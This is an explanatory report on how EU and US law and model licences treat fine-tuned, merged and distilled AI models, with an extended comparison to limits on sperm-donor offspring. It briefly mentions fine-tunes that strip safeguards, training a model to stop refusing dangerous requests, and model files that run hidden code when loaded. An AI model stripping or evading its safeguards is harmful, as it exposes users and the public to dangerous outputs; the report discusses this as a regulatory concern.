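Most people who build on a base model have no legal duty to report its origin to a regulator. The European Union places duties on those who change a model heavily, but it measures the change by the computing power used, and an ordinary fine-tune uses hundreds of times less than the threshold. Licences cover many more descendants, but they often require little more than a notice or a name, which many makers still leave out.

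### The one-third rule

The EU's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning anyone who develops a model that can do a wide range of tasks, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Providers must document the model, give information about it to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under the Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act doesn't specify when whoever fine-tuned a model becomes a provider.

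The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) filled this gap. Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's abilities, its generality or its systemic risk (the danger of large-scale harm that EU law associates with the most capable models). As a rough indicator of such a change, the Commission uses

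M > B / 3,

where M is the number of arithmetic operations that went into the modification and B is the number that went into training the original model.

A modifier who doesn't know B and can't estimate it uses a substitute for B / 3:

- about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original model has systemic risk, which is a third of the 10²⁵ above which the Act presumes the highest capabilities;
- about 3.3 × 10²² operations otherwise, which is a third of the 10²³ that the Commission treats as the usual minimum for a general-purpose model.

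Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token. A full fine-tune has as many weights as the original model, so applying the rule means comparing the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama-2-7B on two trillion tokens, so a modifier would have to train it on about a third as many, or 670 billion more, to become a provider. A fine-tune on one billion tokens, already large for a hobbyist, uses about 1/670 of that amount. In an FAQ, the European Commission accepts that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional cases.

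The substitute figures can be much stricter than the main rule. Suppose training a base model without systemic risk took 9 × 10²⁴ operations. A modifier who knows this becomes a provider if the modification uses more than 3 × 10²⁴ operations. For a modifier who has no way to estimate the figure, the limit is 3.3 × 10²², which is 90 times lower. A base model's developer can therefore shift duties onto modifiers by keeping its training figures secret. But a modifier can usually estimate the operations from the number of weights and tokens, and the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%.

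A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification. The European Commission (2025) limits the copyright policy and the summary of training data to the data the modifier added. If the original model had systemic risk, the law presumes that the new one has it too. The modifier must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

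The public summary is the closest EU law comes to requiring a record of a model's lineage. The Commission's template for it has a field for the models that a modified model was built on, so modifiers above the threshold have to name the parent publicly. Modifiers below the threshold don't have to publish a summary.

### How EU law draws the family

Under the guidelines, the way a model's training operations are counted depends on how it descends from earlier models. If a developer fine-tunes or merges existing models, the operations that produced their weights count towards the new model's total. Merging two models that each took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train would give a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the systemic-risk threshold, even though averaging their weights takes almost no computing power.

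The parents of a merge nearly always have a shared ancestor, but the relevant paragraph is unclear about whether that ancestor counts once or twice. If both parents were light fine-tunes of the same base, counting the base once would give a total of only about 6 × 10²⁴. It is also unclear whether the second parent's training counts as part of the modification. If it does, somebody who averages two models on a home computer could exceed the one-third threshold.

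The rules are more lenient on distillation, because the student's total excludes the operations used to train the teacher. It does include the operations the teacher used to write the student's training text, unless that text is public. Suppose a teacher took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train and uses 100 billion weights for each token. Writing ten billion tokens for a student would take about 2 × 10²¹ operations. If the student's own training took 10²⁴ operations, adding these would barely change its total, which would stay at about a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold however closely the student matched the teacher.

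Under the guidelines, whether a changed model counts as a new one also depends on who changed it. All the versions that one company develops from the same large training run count as a single model. Hugging Face lists Alibaba's instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B as a child of the base model, but under EU law they are the same model. The European Commission says it chose this reading to give companies legal certainty, because nobody has found a good boundary between a minor update and a new model.

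Under this reading, a model's descent can determine its compliance deadline. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A company's new release can also have the later deadline if it comes from the same training run as an older model. The Commission notes that officials may need unpublished technical details to tell whether it does. Comparing the weights could show whether two releases are related, which could at least expose a company that claimed the extra time for an unrelated model.

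### What changed in 2026

The one-third rule stayed the same, but the Commission can now enforce the duties attached to it. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the powers took effect on 2 August. The Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a cautious approach in which the office first discusses problems with a company and uses its formal powers if the discussions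 fail.

EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported in June that EU governments had given final approval to a law simplifying parts of the AI Act. The Commission's summary of the proposal mentions later dates for high-risk uses and less paperwork for smaller companies, but doesn't mention any change for those who modify models. The one-third figure comes from the guidelines, so the Commission can revise it without a new law. The guidelines aren't binding, and a court could reject the figure.

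### Small changes with large effects

The main objection to the one-third rule is that computing power is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. In the distillation experiments by Rawat and colleagues, 1,000 answers were enough to make a small model clearly better at mathematics. Even at several thousand tokens each, those answers would total a few million tokens, whereas a typical base model is trained on trillions. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests may take no more data than that.

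The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that a fine-tune below the threshold can bring new biases and risks without anyone updating the documentation, because its maker isn't a provider. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible, even though the Act doesn't oblige modifiers to tell that provider what they changed. The firm recommends contracts that require modifiers to report changes and allow audits. Such contracts could work for a company with 50 business customers, but not for one whose model anyone can download anonymously.

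Small changes can also add up. If three companies in turn each add training equal to 30% of the base model's, the last model has had 90% more training than the base, but no company has crossed the threshold. Orrick points out that the guidelines don't settle whether even one company's repeated changes count together, and advises companies to keep a running total.

A separate rule covers some important changes that take little compute. It applies to AI systems, meaning complete products and not just the models inside them. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that anyone who changes a system in a way that makes it high-risk may become its provider. A company that adapts a general chatbot to screen job applicants can therefore take on a provider's duties without training the model at all. But the rule depends on how the product is used, so it wouldn't apply to someone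 who only uploads a fine-tune with its safeguards removed.

### Judging a model by its behaviour

Regulators could instead compare how the two models behave. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission by outside experts, describes two ways to do this.

One way to measure the change is to score both models in several broad areas of ability and add up the sizes of the differences. If the original scores 3.0, 4.0, 2.5 and 3.5 in four areas, and the altered model scores 3.0, 4.0, 3.5 and 3.0, the distance is 0 + 0 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5. Successive changes in the same direction add up, so a series of small fine-tunes would be harder to miss than under the one-third rule.

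The other is to compare the models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions, with a correction for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and choose the same answer on 90% of them. Two unrelated models with that accuracy would agree on about 65% of questions, mostly because both would be right. The agreement score is therefore (0.90 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

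Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer comparing ability scores to comparing answers, because general-purpose models are defined by their range of abilities and a comparison of answers depends heavily on the choice of questions. But ability scores would miss the loss of a model's safeguards, one of the most worrying changes, if the model were exactly as good at mathematics, reading and programming as before, as it may be. The distance would then be zero. The researchers suggest also measuring what a model tends to do, but leave this for later work.

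They don't propose a threshold for either measure because they consider setting one a political choice. The work that behavioural testing takes is another obstacle. Whoever modifies a model already knows roughly how much computing power it took, but comparing behaviour requires a set of tests for each model, and people add thousands of models to Hugging Face every day. Officials could reasonably use computing power as the routine trigger and save behavioural tests for descendants that are widely used or reported as dangerous.

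### Composer 2 under the rule

Cursor's Composer 2 is a rare example of a model that clearly exceeds the one-third threshold. When it came out in March 2026, a developer found the name of its undisclosed base, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in its network traffic. According to VentureBeat, the previous Composer model had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it again. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot employees with the discovery.

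Cursor confirmed the connection within hours. By its account, the base supplied about a quarter of the total computing power, so Cursor's own training took about three times as many operations as the base's:

M / B = 0.75 / 0.25 = 3.

The threshold is one third, so the modification was nine times the threshold. This conclusion depends little on the exact share, because Cursor would have stayed below the threshold only if the base had supplied more than three quarters of the total computing power. The Decoder reports the figure as a quarter of the "pretraining", not of all the computing power, but this wouldn't change the conclusion either.

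Some of Cursor's computing may not count towards the threshold. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only operations that contribute directly to changing the weights, and reinforcement learning also uses many operations to generate attempts at each task. But Composer 2 would stay above the threshold unless at least eight ninths of Cursor's computing were excluded.

Composer 2 may even have systemic risk under EU law, although Kimi K2.5 probably doesn't. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion of its roughly one trillion weights for each token. Moonshot has reported about 15.5 trillion tokens of training for its predecessor, Kimi K2, and about 15 trillion more for K2.5. This gives

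6 × 32 billion × 30.5 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is below the threshold of 10²⁵. If this is a quarter of Composer 2's total, the total is about 2.3 × 10²⁵. These are rough figures, but the total would exceed 10²⁵ even if only Kimi K2's original training counted as the base.

Cursor could reply that Composer 2 isn't a general-purpose model, since the Commission allows exceptions for large models with a narrow range of abilities. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger told Bloomberg that the model was trained only on code and couldn't write poems or help with taxes. However, Cursor's technical report describes the data for the first stage of training as mostly code, and Composer 2 might well have kept some of the other skills of its base, which was a general model. Officials could settle this by testing Composer 2 on tasks other than coding.

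If Composer 2 is a general-purpose model and Cursor offers it in the EU, the one-third rule makes Cursor its provider. Cursor would then have to name Kimi K2.5 in the public summary of training data. This duty was in force in March 2026, but until August the Commission couldn't fine anyone for ignoring it.

The successor, Composer 2.5, is further above the threshold. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of the computing power behind it at 85%, which works out to 17 times the threshold. This time, Cursor's *Composer 2.5* openly names Kimi K2.5 as the starting point.

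Moonshot publicly congratulated Cursor in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), saying it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation". It added that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models, under an authorized commercial partnership.

### American laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model. A company that builds on existing weights can therefore come under the law, but almost no descendant reaches the threshold. Composer 2's estimated total, for example, is about a quarter of it.

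Developers covered by SB 53 must publish a report before they release a new model or a substantially modified version. The report must give details such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. The required details don't include the parent model, so a developer could comply without naming the base of even a very large fine-tune.

New York's legislature paid more attention to descendants in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and models distilled from them at a cost of more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Neither state requires the maker of an ordinary fine-tune to name the parent model.

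American procurement rules can restrict models based on who developed them without making clear whether the restriction covers models derived from them. The defence law against DeepSeek's AI, for example, doesn't mention other people's fine-tunes. If an American company fine-tunes DeepSeek's weights, a contractor could argue that the American company developed the resulting model, and an official could reply that DeepSeek developed nearly all of it. A purchasing department concerned about descent should define in the contract which derived models are covered and say whether they include distilled models.

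### What licences require

A licence is the developer's permission to use the model, with conditions attached. Some conditions apply only when someone passes on a copy, while others also apply to products that run the model on a company's own servers.

| Licence | When the main duty applies | What the builder must do | Does it mention training on outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | passing on copies of the model or substantial parts of it | keep the copyright and licence notice | no |
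| Apache 2.0 | passing on copies or modified versions | include the licence, keep existing notices and mark changed files | no |
| Kimi K2.5 (modified MIT) | as for MIT, and in large commercial products | keep the notice and display "Kimi K2.5" in the product | no |
| Llama 3.1 and later | distributing a model or offering a product that contains it | include the agreement, display "Built with Llama" and start a new model's name with "Llama" | yes |
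| Gemma terms, up to Gemma 3 | sharing the model or offering it as a hosted service | pass on the terms and use restrictions, and mark changed files | yes |

MIT and Apache licences impose few conditions. Someone may fine-tune an Apache-licensed Qwen model and sell the result under different terms, as long as they keep the original notices with the copies. A company that only sells answers from the model doesn't pass on a copy, so it usually doesn't have to mention Qwen.

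Moonshot's extra clause closes this gap for large companies. It applies to commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, whether or not they pass on the weights. In November 2025, Cursor had announced annualized revenue of over $1 billion, or more than $80 million a month, well above the threshold. VentureBeat doubts that Cursor was originally meeting the attribution requirement. But a developer can offer a customer different terms in a private contract, so outsiders can't tell whether Cursor still had to display Kimi's name unless the agreement involving Fireworks becomes public.

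Llama's naming rule makes descendants easy to find when makers follow it, as NVIDIA did with Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct. DeepSeek didn't put "Llama" first, as the rule requires, when it named DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which started from a Llama 3.1 model. The rule also applies to anyone who releases a model trained on Llama's outputs. Meta's earlier licence for Llama 2 was stricter and prohibited using the model's outputs to improve any other large language model.

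Google's Gemma terms contain the clearest definition of a derivative. It covers modified versions of Gemma, works based on it, and any model made to behave like Gemma by transferring patterns from its weights or outputs. The last group expressly includes models trained on text that Gemma generated. The text itself isn't a derivative, so a person who publishes a story written by Gemma has none of the duties that apply to derivatives. Outputs count only when a developer gathers them to train a model that is meant to perform like Gemma.

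The definition doesn't cover Gemma 4, which Google released under the Apache licence. That licence has no clause on distillation. A student of Gemma 3 may therefore be a derivative under Google's terms, but a student of Gemma 4 is not. An investigator has to identify the teacher's version as well as its family, and even the family is difficult to identify with the tests for distillation.

Licence terms also affect EU duties. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk don't have to prepare the technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The guidelines exclude licences from this exemption if they require separate permission above a certain number of users, as Llama's does for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Kimi's clause is harder to classify. It depends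 on scale, which counts against an exemption, but it requires only attribution, which the guidelines allow.

### How often builders comply

Of 320,065 recorded links between a parent and a child model, 14.98% (about 48,000) connect models with different licences. Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to drift from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive ones, often in breach of the parent's licence.

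Someone who builds on an Apache-licensed model may release the result under stricter terms, or license the new parts under MIT, as long as they keep the old notices. But a fine-tuner who labels a derivative of Llama 3.1 as MIT offers users permissions that Meta never granted. Someone who then builds on that derivative in good faith might leave "Llama" out of the name and breach a licence they have never seen. To find out which conditions apply, a builder has to check the model's whole lineage, not just the parent's page.

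Matching labels don't prove compliance either. Jewitt and colleagues found that about 96% of the models in their study of permissive licences lacked the required licence text. Most of the makers were probably careless rather than hiding something, because adding a text file takes little effort. Hubs could fix much of this by copying the parent's licence and notices into every new repository that declares a parent.

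Rakuten's case shows how little a permissive licence may require. DeepSeek publishes its later V3 models under the MIT licence. If Rakuten AI 3.0 started from one of them, the licence let Rakuten fine-tune the model, rename it and present it as its own product, and did not stop Rakuten from calling it a leading Japanese model. Rakuten would still have had to keep DeepSeek's notice in the files, and the credit it later added could satisfy that requirement from then on.

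MiniMax's licence, or a private agreement between the companies, would determine whether HUMAIN had to name MiniMax M3. But HUMAIN described its model as "100% Saudi", and a buyer who paid for a model without foreign ancestry might have a complaint about false advertising even if MiniMax had agreed to everything. Licences protect the parent model's developer, who may have no interest in correcting what customers believe.

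### Could a developer enforce these terms?

Whether copyright protects a model's weights is unsettled. Copyright generally requires a human author, but an automatic training process determines the value of each weight. A developer could argue that its staff made creative decisions about the data and the design. If that argument failed, the licence would work only as a contract, which binds people who agreed to it. Someone who downloaded a copy without the licence file from a third party could say they never agreed to it.

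Claims about distillation are weaker still. An American appeals court held in 2025 that a work made by AI alone can't have copyright, so the owner of a teacher model will usually have to rely on a contract. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models. Such a term may bind the customer who collected the outputs, but it is much less likely to bind a stranger who later finds them in a public dataset and trains a student model on them.

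The developer also has to prove descent. This is now relatively easy for a fine-tune with published weights, since comparing the weights can give overwhelming evidence. For a hosted service, the developer may first have to persuade a court to order access to the weights, which an output test could help to justify. Even with proof, the damages for a missing name might be small, because a developer that gives its model away can't easily show that the omission lost it money.

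Base-model developers may also prefer publicity to a lawsuit. Moonshot gained a well-known customer's endorsement from the Composer 2 affair, and a lawsuit would have spoiled that. Cursor, Rakuten and HUMAIN all acknowledged their base models after outsiders exposed them. Public exposure works on companies with a reputation to protect, but an anonymous account that uploads a relabelled model can ignore it.

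## How well do limits on sperm and egg donors work?

Governments have long limited how many descendants one sperm or egg donor can have. Most European countries cap the number of children or families per donor, but clinics and sperm banks have exceeded the caps in more than 200 known cases. Some did so deliberately, while others couldn't have known they were over the limit because nobody kept a total across clinics and countries.

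### A donor with a hidden mutation

In 2005, a Danish student began donating sperm to European Sperm Bank in Copenhagen, which sold it under the name Kjeld. EBU's *Donor 7069* (2025), an investigation by European public broadcasters, traced the sperm to 67 clinics in 14 countries and counted at least 197 children. Westmark (2026), in *Denmark admits failures in sperm bank inspections*, puts the total at 211 or more after further reporting in June.

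Up to a fifth of Kjeld's sperm cells carry a mutation in TP53, a gene that suppresses tumours. The rest of his body doesn't have it, so he is healthy. The bank says that genetic screening doesn't detect such mutations. A child who develops from an affected sperm cell has the mutation throughout the body and will probably get cancer at some point in life. If a fifth is right, about 40 of the 197 children inherited it. In Spain, three of the 25 children tested had inherited it. By May 2025, doctors knew of 67 of his children, ten of whom had developed cancer.

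The bank received its first warning in 2020, according to DW's *Sperm bank sold man's cancer-linked genes across Europe* (2025). It quarantined the sperm, then resumed sales after a test found nothing. In 2023 the bank learned of another child with the mutation, and new tests found the mutation in some of the sperm. The bank then withdrew the donor permanently.

Belgium legally limits each donor to six women, but 11 clinics there used this donor's sperm to treat 38 women, who had 53 children. At the same rate, six women would have had about eight. Only keeping to the limit could have reduced the number. An earlier withdrawal wouldn't have helped, because the clinics used the sperm only between 2007 and 2017.

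### What a limit can prevent

If Belgium had enforced its limit, the other 32 women would have used other donors, each with his own small chance of an undetected mutation. In a position paper published in June, the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology (ESHRE, 2026) argues that donor limits change neither the risk to an individual family nor how common genetic diseases are in the population.

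A simple calculation shows why. Suppose one donor in 1,000 has an undetected mutation and passes it to half of his children. Here are two ways of producing 100,000 children:

- With 10 children per donor, there are 10,000 donors. About ten carry the mutation, and each has about five affected children, or 50 in total.
- With 100 children per donor, there are 1,000 donors. About one carries the mutation, and he has about 50 affected children.

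A limit therefore makes very large clusters of sick children less likely, but it does not reduce the average number of children affected. That average falls only if someone discovers the mutation while the donor is still in use. ESHRE sees a benefit in spreading a donor's use over time, because a problem may emerge before he reaches the limit.

Countries also introduced limits to stop half-siblings from unknowingly having children together. This risk is small. The Nordic National Ethics Councils' *Call for international limits on the number of children* cites a Swedish estimate that, with ten children per donor in a population of ten million, half-siblings would unknowingly have children together about once in 100 years. ESHRE no longer treats this risk as the main concern, partly because more parents now tell their children about the donor and genetic tests are easy to buy.

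The main argument today is about family size. Many donor-conceived people use commercial DNA tests to look for half-siblings, and often enjoy meeting them. But finding dozens can be overwhelming, and some people say it makes them feel mass-produced. They also can't know how many more will turn up. A donor with 100 children may be unable to answer them all, let alone get to know them. ESHRE acknowledges that evidence of psychological harm is limited, but adds that no evidence shows large groups are harmless. It favours caution because donor-conceived people, unlike donors, never had a choice.

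### Families, women and children

National limits use different units. The last column below converts them into children at about 1.4 per family, the rate among Kjeld's Belgian families.

| Country | Limit per sperm donor | Approximate number of children |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 15 families (recommended, not law) | 21 |
| Denmark | 12 families | 17 |
| Netherlands | 12 families | 17 |
| United Kingdom | 10 families | 14 |
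| France | 10 children | 10 |
| Belgium | 6 families | 8 |
| Sweden | 6 families | 8 |
| Finland | 5 women | 7 |
| Spain | 6 children, including the donor's own family | 6 or fewer |
| Cyprus | 1 child | 1 |

It can be unclear what a country's limit counts. ESHRE gives Denmark's limit as 12 families, while the Nordic councils describe it as 12 pregnancies. A couple who have two children from separate pregnancies would count once under a family limit but twice under a pregnancy limit. Belgium's law refers to six women, so a female couple who each give birth might count twice there but only once under a family limit.

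ESHRE prefers to limit the number of families per donor rather than the number of children. Under a limit on children, a birth in one family could prevent another from using embryos it had already frozen. Parents also often want the same donor for a second child. But a family limit doesn't fix the number of half-siblings, which can keep growing for years after the last new family has joined.

National limits generally don't cap a donor's total across countries. If each limit covers only treatment in its own country, a donor could have 46 families across Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK without anyone breaking a rule. ESHRE points out that even a limit of one family per EU country would allow 27 families.

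Some sperm banks set their own worldwide limits. European Sperm Bank allows 75 families for most donors, or about 105 children at the Belgian rate, and 25 families for some donors offered in selected countries. Its competitor Cryos told the EBU's reporters that it had no worldwide limit. Customers can pay more for a donor used by fewer families. At European Sperm Bank, ten portions of sperm from a donor reserved for one family started at €39,000, compared with just over €6,000 without a family limit. Voluntary limits can also be weak, and DW concludes that the number of Kjeld's children clearly exceeded the bank's own policy.

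### How banks and clinics enforce a limit

Many banks keep count with "pregnancy slots", which work like this:

1. A clinic buys a slot for each new patient who wants a particular donor.
2. After treatment, the clinic reports whether the patient had a child and whether she has any frozen embryos left.
3. If she has neither, the bank releases the slot for someone else. Otherwise the slot stays taken.
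4. When all the slots are taken, the bank accepts no new families for that donor.

The slot stays taken when a clinic doesn't report. This matters because a bank that counted only reported births would exceed its limit whenever clinics forgot to report. If clinics reported 60% of new families and the bank stopped at 12 reports, the donor would have about 20 families.

A national register can do the same for all the clinics in a country. *New sperm donation rules to enforce 12-family limit for donors* (DutchNews, 2025) describes the Dutch system. Each donor has a personal code and 12 codes for mothers, and each woman who conceives uses up one of them.

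A separate procedure applies when a donor may have a genetic disease. According to the Danish Patient Safety Authority's *Regulation of sperm donation in Denmark*, a bank that can't rule out a significantly increased risk must quarantine the sperm and alert the authority and the clinics. A geneticist then assesses the risk. If the risk is significantly increased, the bank bans the sperm permanently, and the clinics have to contact every woman they treated with it.

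The last step is the slowest, because a bank often doesn't know who the patients are. Clinics across Europe received the alert about Kjeld in November 2023, but one woman in Paris didn't hear from her Belgian clinic until June 2025, because it had lost her file when it changed computer systems. Her daughter turned out to have the mutation. In an online group of 16 parents, about half had received no notice. European Sperm Bank also refused to tell a cancer researcher how many children there were, citing the donor's right to data protection, so doctors can't tell when they have found them all.

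### Why nobody noticed

Belgium's limit failed largely because its clinics import most of their sperm. In 2014, Thijssen and colleagues found that 63% of Belgian inseminations with donor sperm used sperm from Denmark, a figure that ESHRE cites. Belgium's medicines agency now says that about 85% of the sperm used in Belgian clinics comes from foreign banks, as reported in The Brussels Times' *Genetic issues and broken legal limits* (2026). (The second figure covers all foreign banks, so the two don't measure a trend.)

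Only one of the 11 Belgian clinics broke the six-woman limit on its own, by treating nine women with Kjeld's sperm. The other ten treated an average of three each, so each would have seemed, from its own files, to be obeying the law. The bank had supplied all 11 clinics, so it was better placed to see the problem. It has admitted that donors exceeded limits in some countries, and partly blames "inadequate reporting from the clinics, non-robust systems and fertility tourism". Many of the women treated in Belgium had travelled from France, Germany or the Netherlands, whose authorities couldn't count treatments abroad.

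By September 2026, the Belgian agency had identified 121 breaches of the limit, 31 of them reported that year. It attributes the rise partly to more inspections and better reporting, and says the list is still incomplete. In one new case, which closely resembled Kjeld's, Cryos had sent sperm from a donor with a probably harmful mutation to 24 countries, and 39 Belgian families had 53 children with it. The agency can issue warnings and refer breaches within a single clinic to prosecutors. Egg donors can exceed the limit too, though the numbers are lower because egg donation is more invasive. BRF's *Höchstgrenze auch bei Eizellenspende überschritten* reports two such cases at one Belgian clinic.

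Danish officials could have checked the exporters but rarely did. One official told the EBU's reporters that compliance with the limits was "a trust-based system". A September 2026 review covered 373 sperm bank inspection reports dating back to 2013. Only three explicitly recorded a spot check of donor limits, according to Westmark. The review also showed that European Sperm Bank had reported 81 cases of donors exceeding Denmark's limit of 12 families.

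In October, the Danish authority admitted that it had also skipped mandatory inspections after reports of serious incidents, such as a genetic disease in a donor's child. *Styrelse erkender mangelfuld kontrol med sædbanker* (B.T., 2026) adds that the authority had reported European Sperm Bank to the police, and that the government wants a full account by the end of January 2027. *Sædbank-skandalen* (Hole, 2026) reports that Norway's health directorate doesn't know whether Norwegian clinics used any of the 81 donors.

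Donors can also get around a limit by donating to several banks. BASG's *European Sperm Bank* (2021), an Austrian safety notice, describes a man who was registered with European Sperm Bank as "RUNE" and with Cryos as "MULD". Each bank could have kept an accurate count without knowing about the other's. Private donations, which people arrange themselves, are even harder to count. In 2023, a Dutch court ordered a man to stop donating after he had fathered at least 550 children through clinics, sperm banks and private arrangements.

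### What the Dutch register revealed

From 1992, a professional guideline in the Netherlands limited each donor to 25 children, but nobody kept a central count. In April 2025, a new law made the 12-family limit binding and set up a national register, with records going back to 2004. BioNews' *At least 85 mass sperm donors discovered in the Netherlands* reports that at least 85 donors had exceeded the old limit. Most had between 26 and 40 children, and some had 50 to 75. At least ten were fertility doctors. Donorkind, an organisation that supports donor families, estimates that at least 3,000 children have 25 or more half-siblings.

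Some of the excess arose because donors went to several clinics, or because mothers came back for more children and nobody updated the total. But DutchNews' *At least 85 mass donors implicated in fertility clinic scandal* (2025) reports that some clinics knowingly broke the limit, and that clinics exchanged sperm without proper paperwork. A register helps with the first kind of problem, but it can expose misconduct by clinics only if they enter their records honestly.

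One clinic had 36 donors over the limit. Its owner, TFP Fertility, says that about 20 years ago the clinic decided to read "25 children" as "25 families". At the Belgian rate, that would allow about 35 children per donor. In 2018, a professional committee advised clinics to count each donor's children and inform the mothers and donors if the total exceeded 25. According to NL Times (2026), this clinic said nothing until the summer of 2025, although two of its managers had sat on the committee.

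The register has shown that clinics broke the old guideline for years, but it is too new to show whether they will keep to the 12-family limit. BioNews notes that the new rules don't cover imported sperm. This is a large gap, because some Dutch clinics use Danish sperm in over 60% of treatments, according to a report the Nordic councils cite.

### The proposal for a European limit

ESHRE's paper proposes a limit of 50 families per donor across the EU, falling gradually to 15 or fewer. Countries with lower limits would keep them. Clinics would also stop giving a donor's sperm or eggs to new families 20 years after the first donation, to avoid very large age gaps between half-siblings.

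The paper's main reasons for the limit are psychological and practical. Donors and donor-conceived people would know the maximum number of families in advance, and the groups would be smaller. The limit starts high so that banks have time to recruit more donors. ESHRE wants a European donor register to enforce the limit. Until one exists, donors would declare all previous donations and promise not to donate privately, and banks would count every family with an unknown outcome as having had a child.

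Sweden, with Belgium's support, had already raised the issue with EU health ministers in June 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *International limits on the number of children per sperm or egg donor* (2025). From August 2027, EU rules will require banks to use registers to monitor national limits, but the rules set no EU-wide limit. ESHRE believes the European Commission could add one through a delegated act, a way of supplementing a law without passing a new one.

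Cryos opposes a mandatory limit. In ESHRE's *Stakeholder review report*, the company argues that a limit would make sperm scarcer, which would raise prices, lengthen waits, shut out poorer patients and push others into the unregulated market. It would rather give parents full information and let them choose. Cryos has a financial interest, but ESHRE expects the same side effects if recruitment doesn't keep up. If every donor reached the limit, 3,000 families would need 40 donors at a limit of 75 families each, 60 at 50, and 200 at 15. Lowering the limit from 75 to 50 therefore looks manageable, but lowering it from 50 to 15 would require banks to find more than three times as many donors.

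The Danish trade association for egg and sperm donation takes a softer line than Cryos. It supports an EU-wide limit if a central register and more recruitment come with it.

Many donor-conceived people think 50 is far too many. Spenderkinder, a German association of donor-conceived people, told DW that it wants a worldwide limit of six families. In a 2022 survey by the U.S. Donor Conceived Council, donor-conceived people favoured an average limit of 7.1 families, parents 12.1 and sperm donors 17.5. The council is an advocacy group, so its respondents may have had stronger views than most. In a 2020 survey of 233 active donors in Denmark and the United States, 48.5% were comfortable with more than 100 children or said the number didn't matter.

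Two British campaign groups, Stop Surrogacy Now UK and Surrogacy Concern, object that 50 families could easily mean more than 100 half-siblings. ESHRE replies that any EU-wide limit would be stricter than having none, as now. At the Belgian rate of children per family, a limit of 50 families would have stopped Kjeld at about 70 children, roughly a third of the known total. But the limit would have worked only if somebody had been counting, and Denmark's existing limit of 12 families failed because nobody was. A European register would be worth having even if governments never agreed on a limit, because it could also help clinics find the families when a donor turns out to carry a disease.

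## Could the number of descendants be capped, or its disclosure required?

Once a base model's weights are public, nobody could reliably enforce a limit on its descendants. A cap would also restrict the number of files, when the danger depends mostly on how people use them. None of the sources cited here proposes a numerical cap. Requiring disclosure is more practical, because makers could name the parents of every model they publish and model hubs could check many of these claims.

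### The harm a cap would address

Many products could fail together because they share a base model. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls this a single-model systemic risk and attributes it to one model's widespread use across critical infrastructure.

Suppose 1,000 products run on descendants of one base model, and that model has a 1% chance of a hidden fault that disables them all. If ten base models each support 100 products instead, and each has its own 1% chance of such a fault, the expected number of failed products is ten in both cases. The chance of at least one fault rises from 1% to nearly 10%, but the chance of losing all 1,000 products falls from 1% to practically zero. As with sperm donors, a limit on descendants would make the largest clusters of failures rarer without reducing the average number of failures.

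This benefit depends on two assumptions, that models inherit their parent's faults and that different base models have different faults. The evidence for inheritance is fairly good for some kinds of fault, but the assumption that base models fail independently looks weak.

### What children inherit

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) studied 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security company had flagged, for example because loading the file could run hidden code. Of these, 136 had a total of 419 declared children. The company had also flagged 43 of the children, or about 10%, compared with roughly 1% of all the repositories it had scanned. The true share may be higher, since nobody had scanned most of the 24 children of one popular flagged model, and 20 of those 24 still used the parent's unsafe file format.

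This kind of fault is in the file format, not in what the model has learned, so a maker can remove it by saving the weights in a safer format. Inheritance also explains few of the known cases, since only 57 of the 3,765 flagged models that declared a parent had a parent that was also flagged. It is more troubling that warnings stay on the parent's page, where users of the children are unlikely to see them.

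Descendants can also lose safeguards that their parent had. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared Meta's instruction-following Llama-3.2-1B with eight public relatives, which scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety. One of the eight was an ancestor, the base model that Meta had started from. Without it, the average drop was 3.1 points. Individual models ranged from 14 points worse to 6 points better, and four Qwen relatives showed no average drop.

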